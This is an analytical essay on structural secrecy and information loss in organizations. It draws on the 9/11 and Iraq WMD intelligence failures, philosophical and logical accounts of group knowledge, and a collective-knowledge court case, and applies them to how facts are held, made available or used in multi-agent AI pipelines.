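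The US government's 9/11 Commission found a different problem. Two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, had come to the CIA's attention in January 2000, when Mihdhar attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA knew he had an American visa but did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist. In March it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in its Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none acted on it, and the officer who had followed the case had moved on to other work.

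On June 11, 2001, three analysts met in New York with FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, a Navy ship. The commission calls one analyst, from the FBI, "Jane" and another, from the CIA, "Dave". The third, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit, had not yet looked into the Kuala Lumpur meeting. Jane showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why the pictures had been taken. She had found reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but she believed she could not share them with criminal investigators. The agents would have recognized the facility from their earlier work.

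Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, and that a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad, who had helped direct the Cole bombing. Nobody asked Dave what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed that he would have spoken up if he had the answers, so she misread his silence much as NASA's managers misread the silence on a muted telephone line before the Challenger launch. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

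In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and the New York office about the number of suspicious people attending aviation schools in Arizona. He suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending them, and recommended contacting the schools and checking visa applicants. Nobody acted on the recommendations, and the managers he had addressed at headquarters did not see his memo until after the attacks.

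In August FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop under an intelligence warrant, the agents had to connect him to a foreign power, and headquarters did not think they had done so. The FBI learned only after the attacks that Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with investigators, recognized Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan. The commission believes this identification would have settled the argument over the warrant.

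George Tenet, the director of the CIA, heard about Moussaoui on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

The agencies didn't put these pieces together partly because of how they divided their work. Those that watched foreign threats expected attacks abroad, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack it. A CIA official told the commission that his agency played a "zone defense" that followed places, while the FBI followed individuals.

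The same thing happened inside the CIA. In April 2001 it began analyzing information about someone called Mukhtar, who seemed to be planning attacks. In June it received a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the organizer of the September 11 plot, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On August 28 the Bin Ladin unit received a cable reporting that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname, but nobody connected it with the earlier information. The CIA had assigned his case to a branch that caught fugitives, so no unit was responsible for working out what new information about him meant.

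The main fault before September 11 was that nobody connected the separate pieces of information, but some doubts and suspicions were also left out of summaries. On September 4, FBI headquarters sent six agencies a message about Moussaoui. It omitted the case agent's suspicion that he planned to hijack an airplane but included an aviation official's comment that Middle Easterners often attended American flight schools.

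### The source called Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They claimed with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and said it could make them in mobile facilities. After the invasion, investigators found neither. *Case Study* (2005), by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traced the claim about mobile facilities mainly to one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball.

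A foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball and would not let the Americans question him in person. It passed his information to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 of his reports. Officials there considered themselves a "conduit" and left it to analysts to judge his reliability. But the analysts could not do that, because they could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible.

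The doubts about him changed as they moved through the CIA.

| Date | Who spoke or wrote | What they conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | A second foreign service, to the CIA | Much of his reporting seemed true, but some of his behavior was typical of fabricators |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service handling him, to a CIA division chief | He was "crazy" and might be a fabricator |
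| December 19, 2002 | A senior officer from that division, at a CIA meeting | The CIA had not checked him properly and should not rely on him; a weapons analyst strongly disagreed |
| December 20, 2002 | The deputy director's assistant, in a draft memo about the meeting | American agencies had judged him credible after an "exhaustive review", though "legitimate questions" remained |
| February 5, 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell, at the United Nations | Iraq had mobile weapons facilities; no CIA leader had told him of the doubts |

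The commission concluded that the criticism became less pointed in writing and as it rose through the CIA. But witnesses disagree about whether it reached the top. The division chief said he had told both Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, about the problem before Powell spoke. McLaughlin remembered no such warning, and Tenet said Curveball never came up in the conversation. If the division chief is right, the warning reached two senior officials who failed to pass it on, which would not be structural secrecy.

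Structural secrecy explains an earlier step better. The division chief first thought the lunchtime warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He did not know how much the analysts relied on Curveball. Readers of the Estimate could not tell either, because it cited "multiple sensitive sources". Two of those sources had supplied a single report each, and the Pentagon already knew that another was a fabricator.

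The CIA's weapons analysts had heard many of the doubts about Curveball and still believed him. They had satellite images of a wall across the route his mobile laboratories supposedly took, but speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool them. The commission contrasts this with September 11, saying that the analysts working on Iraq knew what their colleagues were thinking, but most of them thought the same thing.

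The known fabricator is a purer example of structural secrecy. He had come to the Pentagon through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the Pentagon's service issued a notice that he had made up his information, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognize that the report was his. By July they were using the report again, and it later contributed to both the Estimate and Powell's speech. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but he said nothing because he did not know that the information under discussion came from the fabricator.

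### A dissent that reached the leaders

The agencies also argued about high-strength aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as the rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged that Iraq was highly unlikely to use the tubes for rockets, which strengthened the CIA's confidence. The Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received its reports. The WMD Commission thinks they should have looked harder. Structural secrecy may have kept the dimensions from these analysts, but the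 CIA chose not to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. It turned down an officer's suggestion to get them because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

The dissent did reach leaders. The CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, and the Estimate included the objections of the Energy and State Departments. But the presentation weakened the dissent, because phrases such as "most agencies" gave no extra weight to the experts on nuclear technology.

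The agencies' apparent agreement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program was also misleading. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases, the activities of Iraqi scientists and reports about uranium from Africa. A reader who saw only the shared conclusion would not learn that each agency found the other's main evidence inadequate.

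The Estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, which encouraged leaders to read only its Key Judgments. It twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before acknowledging, on page 13, that analysts knew less about the program than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles for the president each morning, had even less room to explain doubts. A stream of articles on one subject could look like growing confirmation even when they all came from the same source. In the Pearl Harbor example, a repeat of the first sign would leave the chance of attack at 3.5 percent, but a reader who mistook the repeat for an independent sign would put the chance at 39 percent.

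Analysts could mislead one another in a similar way. Some chemical weapons specialists had begun to think that Iraq had few such weapons left. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon would probably hide the other. The chemical assessment reflected his claims but not the doubts about him. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion without the uncertainty behind it.

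So the main communication fault over Iraq was that caveats were lost or weakened, though the commission gives more weight to the analysts' assumptions. The agencies' structure also does not explain everything leaders said. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) reported that Vice President Dick Cheney called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" in September 2002. The CIA had been telling senior policymakers about a dispute over them.

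Fear may also have played a part. The WMD Commission found no political pressure on analysts to change their judgments, but Cirincione (2005) called its work "half a report" and pointed to its account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" about Curveball. If managers punish people for raising doubts, the silence that follows is not structural secrecy.

The doubts stayed out of sight for a long time. According to The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence*, Porter Goss, who became CIA director in September 2004, first learned how the agency had handled them from the commission's report. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that the commission had details his year-long investigation had not uncovered. Vaughan's definition covers overseers who fail to learn what goes on inside an organization, but these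 facts alone do not show whether anyone withheld the information.

### Secrets kept on purpose

Some of these barriers were deliberate. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and open each one only to people who need it for their work. An enemy who learns of a source can cut it off or kill someone. Before Powell's speech, CIA officers warned that Iraq would kill Curveball's family if it discovered who he was.

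A compartment exists because someone decided to keep others out, usually for a reason, and someone with authority can make an exception. Structural secrecy arises without such a decision, so nobody thinks to review it. People outside a compartment may also know that it exists. In August 2001 Jane told one of the Cole investigators that he could not join a search for Mihdhar. He knew what he was missing and protested by email that "someday someone will die". Powell had no comparable hint about Curveball. Both kinds of secrecy can still affect a decision in the same way, because the person who needs the fact does not have it.

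Deliberate secrecy can also spread further than intended. Jane excluded the investigator because of "the wall", a set of rules that limited what the FBI's intelligence side could share with criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission found that she and everyone else involved had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had approved sharing its information with the investigator, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case. Instead the FBI gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, with 30 days to begin. The wall was deliberate, but the misunderstanding that excluded an experienced investigator was much closer to structural secrecy because nobody intended it.

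When agencies compartment information, people can miss facts that nobody meant to keep from them. In January 2001, a source shared by the CIA and FBI identified Khallad in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. The CIA officer present usually did not translate the interviews for his FBI colleague. The FBI received the reports the CIA distributed, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports. The 9/11 Commission describes the two men as friends and suggests that the CIA officer may not have understood why the photograph mattered.

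Secrecy about sources can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Intelligence services in different countries often share a report without identifying the person behind it. Several services may then rely on the same person and treat their agreement as confirmation. The WMD Commission thinks extensive sharing helps explain why so many Western services agreed about Iraq.

### Would anyone have seen it at the time?

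The investigators knew the outcome of each case. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An investigator picks out the March 2000 cable because it concerns a man who became a hijacker, but the people who opened it at the time did not know he would become one.

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, goes further and argues that no reorganization can prevent such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates that reach them. He cites an anecdote about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and rejected his colleagues' predictions of war every year. The official was wrong only twice, so believing the predictions would have meant a false alarm in almost every year.

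Betts also notes that Israel's military command considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. Because the chief of staff had been wrong in May, he no longer had the credibility to challenge his intelligence officers in October. The lessons of different failures also conflict. A Senate committee thought that leaders' preference for raw reports over finished analysis had contributed to an intelligence failure in Cyprus in 1974, but in the 1973 war officials had trusted the finished analysis and disregarded the warning signs.

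This is a strong argument against claims that someone should have predicted the attacks, but a weaker one against the claim that information got lost. To establish a loss, an investigator needs to show from records made at the time that one person had a fact, that a second person was working on a question it affected, and that the fact did not reach the second person.

The fabrication notice passes this test easily. The Pentagon's service had rejected the source in May 2002, so using his report in October was a mistake whether or not Iraq had mobile laboratories. The New York meeting passes too. Dave knew a source had placed Mihdhar with a man who helped direct the Cole bombing, which the agents were investigating. The information would have mattered to their case even if Mihdhar had never hijacked a plane.

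Other examples are weaker. The Phoenix agent was worried about explosives on aircraft and did not foresee suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission does not believe that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. Officials' postwar recollections of conversations about Curveball may also be distorted by hindsight. That is much less of a problem for an email written before the war, in December 2002, by the senior officer who had argued against Curveball. She told her colleagues that, "although no one asked", she thought Curveball might have been embellishing.

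Investigators can also examine whether an agency prepared for a threat it could already imagine. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* faults the CIA's Counterterrorist Center for never working out the telltale signs of an attack using aircraft, such as suspects learning to fly large jets. As a result, nobody had instructions to look for reports like the one from Phoenix.

The lost information would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The 9/11 Commission says finding Mihdhar and Hazmi in time would have taken luck as well as skill. The WMD Commission attributes the error about biological weapons mainly to strong assumptions about Iraq, which better handling of Curveball might not have weakened.

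A remedy for one failure can make another more likely. After September 11, reformers wanted centers where analysts from different agencies could combine their information. Betts later warned, according to a CIA review of his book, that such centers reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers. On Iraq, too many analysts already shared the same assumptions. Sending everyone more reports would also add to the noise that Wohlstetter described. Smaller changes avoid some of these problems. By 2005 the Pentagon's service had begun to reissue a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached, so analysts no longer had to remember which ones to distrust.

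## In what sense does an organization or a pipeline know something?

"NASA knew" can mean that somebody at NASA had the information, that the people making the decision could have got it, or that they took it into account. On the morning of the Challenger launch, managers at the Marshall center knew that Thiokol had first recommended a delay, but the official with the final say did not. People speak just as loosely when they say an AI system "knew" something that appeared in one of its documents. Logicians, philosophers and at least one court have tried to settle when a group knows something. They disagree most about groups whose members together have all the information but have never combined it.

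### Held, available or used

Suppose a toy company employs one chemist who knows that its red paint contains lead. Nobody asks her about the paint, and the directors approve a red toy train. The company held the information because one of its employees had it. It would also have held the information if the only record were a report in a filing cabinet.

The information was available to the directors if they could have got it in time by ordinary means. Availability comes in degrees. The directors could have telephoned the chemist but had no reason to. If a company rule had required them to ask the laboratory about every new paint, the information would have been much more available, even if they had not called.

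In *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, Hiller and Randall (2022) give an example of information that is held but not available. The 1,000 members of their imaginary Pi Society each memorize a different 1,000 digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists the members in the right order. If someone destroys the paper, the members still remember a million digits between them, but nobody can put the digits in order.

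The directors used the information if it played a part in their decision. Directors who heard the chemist out and approved the train anyway would have used it, though badly. Making the decision that the information supports is not enough. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, distinguishes acting on knowledge from acting merely in accordance with it. If the directors drop the red train because blue ones sell better, they act in accordance with what the chemist knows, but her knowledge plays no part in their decision.

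In these terms, structural secrecy mostly concerns information that an organization holds but that is not available to the people who need it.

### What the members could work out together

In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, a person knows a claim if it is true in every situation that the person's information leaves open. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if it is true in every situation compatible with the members' combined knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), which studies networks of computers, describes distributed knowledge more simply as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows.

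Let p be the claim that the paint contains lead, and q the claim that the train is illegal to sell. The chemist knows p but not the law. The company's lawyer knows that p implies q but doesn't know what is in the paint. Nobody knows q. There are four possible combinations of p and q being true or false, and each employee can rule out some of them.

| Situation | Chemist, who knows p | Lawyer, who knows that p implies q | Both together |
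|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, illegal | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Lead, legal | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No lead, illegal | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| No lead, legal | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Neither of them alone can rule out that the train is legal. But only one situation is consistent with their combined knowledge, and in it the train is illegal. So the two have distributed knowledge of q, even if they never meet.

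Halpern and Moses rank the ways a group can know a fact, with distributed knowledge near the bottom. Above it are facts that somebody in the group knows, then facts that everybody knows, then facts that everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. They call moving a fact up from distributed knowledge "fact discovery". One example is detecting a deadlock, in which several computers are each waiting for another and none can continue. At first no single computer can tell that this has happened, but a detection program gathers enough information for at least one of them to know.

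This definition counts much more as knowledge than ordinary speech does. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) emphasizes that the members only need to be able to combine what they know, even if they never do. The paper mentions that one might give each member only five seconds to speak, but the definitions it studies set no such limit. A member can therefore pass on everything in one enormous sentence, which a subagent limited to 1,500 tokens cannot do. The logic also treats people as knowing everything that follows from what they know, so a detective who has all the clues counts as having already solved the case.

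In other ways the definition is too strict for studying real failures. In the invented Pearl Harbor example, two independent signs of an attack raise its probability to 39 percent, but the group still doesn't have distributed knowledge that an attack is coming. False reports such as Curveball's don't count as knowledge either, because nobody can know something false. An investigator usually needs to ask what a careful reader of all the evidence would have concluded.

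Distributed knowledge is also not always what the members would know after talking. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) uses the example of a claim that something is true and that one member does not know it. The chemist and the lawyer might have distributed knowledge that "the paint contains lead and the lawyer doesn't know it", but the claim becomes false as soon as the chemist tells him about the lead. Investigators of structural secrecy make this kind of claim, so they have to establish what each person knew before anyone shared information.

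### Does the toy company know about the lead?

Many philosophers think a group doesn't know something just because its members each know part of it. LSE's *Who Knows* describes a physicist and a mathematician whose separate results together show that parallel universes exist. The two never discuss their work, but an assistant who understands neither result puts both into a pre-written paper and publishes it. The article concludes that the team knows something none of its members knows. The logic is the same as in the example of the chemist and the lawyer, but nobody in the toy company brings their results together.

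On summative views, a group's knowledge consists of what its members know. If most members must know, the toy company does not know about the lead. If one member is enough, the company does know, but then "the company knew" means only that it held the information.

In *When Do Groups Know*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to deciding what a group believes by counting how many of its members believe it. She imagines 99 prison guards who all believe, with good reason, that exactly one of three inmates is planning an escape. A third of them suspect Alan, a third Bart and a third Chris. So 66 guards believe it isn't Alan, 66 believe it isn't Bart and 66 believe it isn't Chris. If a group believes whatever most of its members believe, the guards believe that one of the three is planning an escape and also that it isn't Alan, Bart or Chris.

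Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to believing it as a body. A jury shows the appeal of this view. Every juror may have heard reliable hearsay that the defendant is guilty, but because the judge has excluded it, they jointly accept only the admissible evidence and find him innocent. In a company, the people who make its decisions must make the commitment. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* points out that workers at a local Apple store do not decide what Apple believes. The toy company therefore does not believe its paint contains lead, even if its chemist does, and if its directors have jointly accepted that the paint is safe, the company believes it is safe.

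This makes it too easy for a group to avoid knowing things. If a tobacco company's board could make the company believe that smoking is safe just by accepting that it is, the company would not be lying when it told customers so. In his review of Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn finds her objection convincing but notes that it applies only where members can choose what the group believes. They may not have that choice if the group's charter fixes how it must combine their judgments.

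Alexander Bird's account depends on what a group does with information. He sets three conditions: the group regularly produces claims, as scientists do in journals; it has some way of making the claims more likely to be true, such as peer review; and it uses the claims in later decisions or research. In one of his examples, Dr. Q makes a discovery and dies without publishing it, so science does not know it. Dr. N publishes her discovery, but everyone forgets it after she dies. Bird thinks science still knows it, because scientists can look it up.

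While the chemist keeps her finding to herself, she is in the same position as Dr. Q, and the company doesn't know about the lead. Filing a report would not necessarily change that. Hiller and Randall, who defend a version of Bird's view, say that scientists index old papers because they expect one another to search them. Police who open an archive only occasionally, by contrast, do not know every clue in it. On Hiller and Randall's version, the company knows about the lead only if its procedure for choosing paints draws on the chemist's file. Bird himself remarks that the role information plays in the group's decisions matters more than access to it.

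Lackey thinks that accounts like Bird's confuse what a group knows with what it should have known. In her example, one Chicago police officer knows that a boy is missing, a second knows what T-shirt he was wearing, and a third has seen a child in that T-shirt walking with a man in a park. They never share this information, and it seems wrong to say that the police know where the boy probably is. Hiller and Randall agree, because this police department has no working procedure for combining the reports. If a central computer had collected the reports and printed an alert, they would say that the police knew, even before anyone read it. If the computer had broken down without anyone noticing, the police would not know, although every officer's mind would be the same.

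She also argues that knowledge should guide action. In an imaginary example, members of a United Nations commission enter population figures into a computer, which works out that a birth rate is rising and sends the result to a newspaper. If the members then voted on a related program, the result would not affect their votes because none of them would be aware of it. Hiller and Randall reply that the commission could agree in advance to let the computer's result decide its vote. The commission would then act on the result even though no member was aware of it.

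On Lackey's own account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its decision-makers believe it and their reasons fit together. By this test the toy company does not believe that the paint is dangerous, since only the chemist knows. For a group's belief to be justified, Lackey also requires that it still be probable after the members disclose all the relevant evidence and discuss it rationally. The chemist's evidence would overturn the directors' belief that the paint is safe, so that belief was never justified. This account fits the company's position, because the company did not know about the danger but was still not entitled to its confidence.

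Her account has a gap, though. Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, imagines a tobacco company that adds directors who sincerely think smoking is harmless until they outnumber those who know better. The company would now believe what it told its customers, but it would be no less responsible for the harm. Nagel uses the case to warn against deciding what a group believes based on what we want to blame it for.

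### The bank and the sum of its employees

American courts have sometimes treated an organization as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The law required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank reported none of these until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena.

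The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it merely for having a poor communications network. Convicting it on that basis would come close to making structural secrecy a crime. The appeals court upheld the conviction and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

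*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* says the doctrine stops managers from escaping liability by dividing up work so that no employee knows the whole, and that this is exactly what happened at the Bank of New England. But the court's opinion describes evidence that individual employees knew enough on their own. A former teller testified that she knew McDonough's withdrawals had to be reported, and that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted that head teller and another of helping the bank break the law, so it is hard to tell whose knowledge the jurors relied on.

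The doctrine may also be weaker than it sounds. Adding up what employees knew was not enough to convict the bank, because the jury also had to find that it acted willfully, either through an employee or through flagrant indifference to its duties. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that collective knowledge appears only sporadically in court decisions.

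The sum includes more than any one person knew. At the toy company, nobody had both the chemist's fact and the lawyer's, so nobody knowingly decided to sell an illegal train. The appeals court accepted that there might be no person who had done so, but still held the company responsible. Its rule makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility than as a description of what anyone understood.

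Nagel notes that some legal scholars instead see the bank's fault as willful blindness, in that it avoided learning what it should have learned. This explains the blame without assuming that the bank knew, but it does not cover ordinary structural secrecy, which nobody intends. Others argue that reckless ignorance can be enough for moral responsibility, which could apply to a company that knew its departments did not share information and left them that way.

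### Three places for a fact in a pipeline

An account like Lackey's requires believers, and it is debatable whether a language model believes anything. Nagel suggests a way around this. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner during a conference, because she searched for the restaurant, followed the company's map there and stayed for about 90 minutes. No employee knows this, but Google's systems treat her differently as a result. When she pays cash for a coffee at Starbucks, by contrast, a barista sees her but nothing changes at the company. She considers counting software like Google's among a company's decision-making members. Halpern and Moses require even less, because in their theory a computer's knowledge depends only on the information it started with and the events it has observed.

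In the school heater example, the fact might be that the manufacturer has recalled one of the three heaters. If the recall notice is in the document store, the pipeline holds it, much as a company holds a filed report. Once the retriever returns the notice, it is in the safety subagent's context window and available to that subagent, but still not to the orchestrator.

Suppose the subagent does conclude in its working text that the recall covers one of the heaters, but leaves this out of its report. One component has now put the information together, but the orchestrator still cannot read the conclusion. Engineers who later find the sentence in a log may say that the system knew, but the log shows only that part of the system held the information. The subagent may also have lost it before writing the report, if context compaction replaced its earlier working text with a summary that omitted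 the recall.

A fact is harder to find in a model's trained parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its responses. A model that learned about the recall in training may answer correctly when asked about it directly but never mention it when comparing prices. The parameters contain no passage to look up, so a researcher has to question the model to find out whether the fact is there. The questions must not give away the answer, and they should also cover heaters that were never recalled, since a model that always says "yes" would otherwise seem to know about every recall.

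Logicians have a similar disagreement about whether distributed knowledge includes information that nobody can express. Galimullin and Kuijer describe one definition that includes only what members could tell one another in the language of the logic, and another that includes all their information, however they might share it, even by merging their databases or neural networks. A fact that a model has but cannot put into words would count only under a definition like the second. If every component runs the same model, however, they all have the fact already, so pooling their knowledge would add nothing. The pipeline needs a question that elicits the fact.

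### Showing that a pipeline "knew"

Anyone who says the pipeline knew about the recall should first show where the information was before the answer went out and, if it was in pieces, that the pieces together supported the conclusion. Then they should identify the component that made the decision and the route by which the information could have reached it. If there was no such route, the information was in the pipeline but wasn't available to that component.

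A researcher can test whether the pipeline used the notice by removing it and rerunning the task several times, because a model's answers vary. If the warning disappears from the answers, the pipeline was probably using the notice. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, since the pipeline may have found the recall elsewhere or weighed it against other information.

A full-information control gives a particular model all the documents to test whether they are enough for it to reach the conclusion. If a detective interviewed all three Chicago officers and worked out where the boy was, that would show that the police could have worked it out, but not that they knew, or why nobody had asked. Similarly, if the model spots the recall, that does not show that the orchestrator could have received the notice, or at which handoff the notice disappeared.

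The control can also mislead. A model that learned about the recall in training may answer correctly without using the documents, so researchers should also ask it the same question without them. If the model fails with all the documents, the evidence may have been too weak, or the model may have missed something in a long text. And if information about the recall is stored only in the parameters of a different model used by one of the subagents, the test will omit it even when all the documents are collected.

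## How much is lost when a report passes through several hands?

People who pass on a report usually shorten it, and they tend to cut the doubts first, as in March and Simon's account of uncertainty absorption. Economists have tried to calculate how much survives a chain of retellings. Their simplest formula predicts alarming losses, but it assumes that every part of a report is equally likely to be lost. In practice, a one-sentence report can keep everything needed for a decision or none of it, depending on what the writer leaves out.

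### A 10 percent risk becomes "no objection"

Suppose a company is deciding whether to start a machine. A failure would cost twenty times as much as a delay, so the company should wait if the risk of failure is above 5 percent. An engineer examines the machine and puts the risk at 10 percent. Her manager reports a risk only if he thinks failure is more likely than not, so he tells the director that engineering has no objection. The director starts the machine.

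Nobody has lied, and the manager is right that the machine will probably work. But he applied a 50 percent threshold to a decision that depended on a 5 percent one. Even a director who knows the manager's rule can infer only that the risk is no higher than 50 percent.

Several such reports together can be even more misleading. If the machine has ten parts, each with an independent 10 percent risk of failure, and a different manager reports on each part, the director hears "no objection" ten times. The chance that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A failure is more likely than not, which meets the managers' own standard for a warning, but none of them can give one because each reports on only one part.

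Deimen and Szalay's *Information and Communication in Organizations* includes this kind of loss in a mathematical model. In the model, people who see the facts reduce them to an estimate of what matters to them, and that estimate may leave out what someone else needs. This can happen even when they aren't hiding anything or trying to please a superior.

People also drop doubts even when they have a reason to keep them. In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, asked people to listen to a one-minute economic forecast and pass it on in a voice message. The researchers paid them more when the message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. The forecasts differed in what they predicted and in how reliable the speaker sounded.

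When a forecast was retold once, the prediction had about 34 percent less effect on what listeners believed the forecast said, and the signs of its reliability had 91 percent less effect on how reliable they thought it was. Listeners therefore overestimated the reliability of weak forecasts and underestimated that of strong ones.

Graeber and colleagues conclude that the difference arose because reliability didn't come to mind while people were speaking. The speakers remembered how reliable the forecast was when the researchers asked, and they rated reliability as no less important than the prediction. When the recording screen reminded them to pass on both, the difference disappeared. Lack of space doesn't explain it, because the longest tenth of the messages were about as long as the originals, yet fewer than 30 percent of them mentioned reliability.

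### Multiplying the losses

The economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared a bureaucracy to the children's game of "whispering down the lane". According to an Econlib review of his work, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials distort what they tell their superiors, and that the distortions often accumulate from level to level. He thought the people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

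In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) modeled a firm in which each level carries out a fixed fraction of what the level above intends, so the fractions multiply. By the same reasoning, if each layer passes up a fraction p of the report it receives, n layers pass up pⁿ of the original.

| Fraction each layer passes on | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
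|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

In the school heater example, the retriever, the safety subagent and the orchestrator would each have to select the recall notice for it to reach the answer. If each passed on 80 percent of what it should, the notice would have about an even chance of getting there.

Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts that one drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat after eighteen people had copied it in turn. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, though the participants often felt they had left out only unimportant details. These experiments show how badly repeated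 copying can distort a message, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a safety report loses information, because the participants had nothing at stake in copying accurately.

Other economists disputed that losses multiply. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors increase in direct proportion to the length of the chain. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a constant rate of loss can affect only what has survived so far. The reply is correct, but the difference is small in a short chain. Three layers that each lose 5 percent lose 15 percent in total by addition and 14 percent by multiplication.

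A more serious weakness is the assumption that losses are independent and equally likely for important and trivial items. If a report contains 100 items and each of three layers passes on 80 percent at random, about 51 items reach the top. But if every layer drops the same kind of item, the first layer removes all 20 of them and the other 80 reach the top.

The director is better off with these 80 items than with a random 51 if the missing 20 were trivial details. But if the missing 20 were the engineers' doubts, the director is worse off, because a random 51 would have included about half of them.

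Graeber and colleagues found this kind of uneven loss after one retelling. If the same rates held for three retellings, the prediction would keep about 29 percent of its influence on listeners, while information about its reliability would keep less than a tenth of 1 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because later speakers in a longer chain would start from messages that were already vague. But they show that an average rate of loss is a poor guide to whether a warning gets through.

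### Why organizations filter anyway

An organization can't avoid these losses by sending everything to the top. Downs assumed that decision-makers can absorb only so much. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites his rule that the longer messages are on average, the fewer people an official can hear from. A director with an hour a day can listen to six people for ten minutes each or to sixty people for one minute each. If everyone sends her forty pages, she stops reading at some point, perhaps before the page that matters.

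Williamson described how executives come to know less about each part of a firm as it grows. When a fully occupied executive takes on a new division, he has to give up some detail about the old ones.

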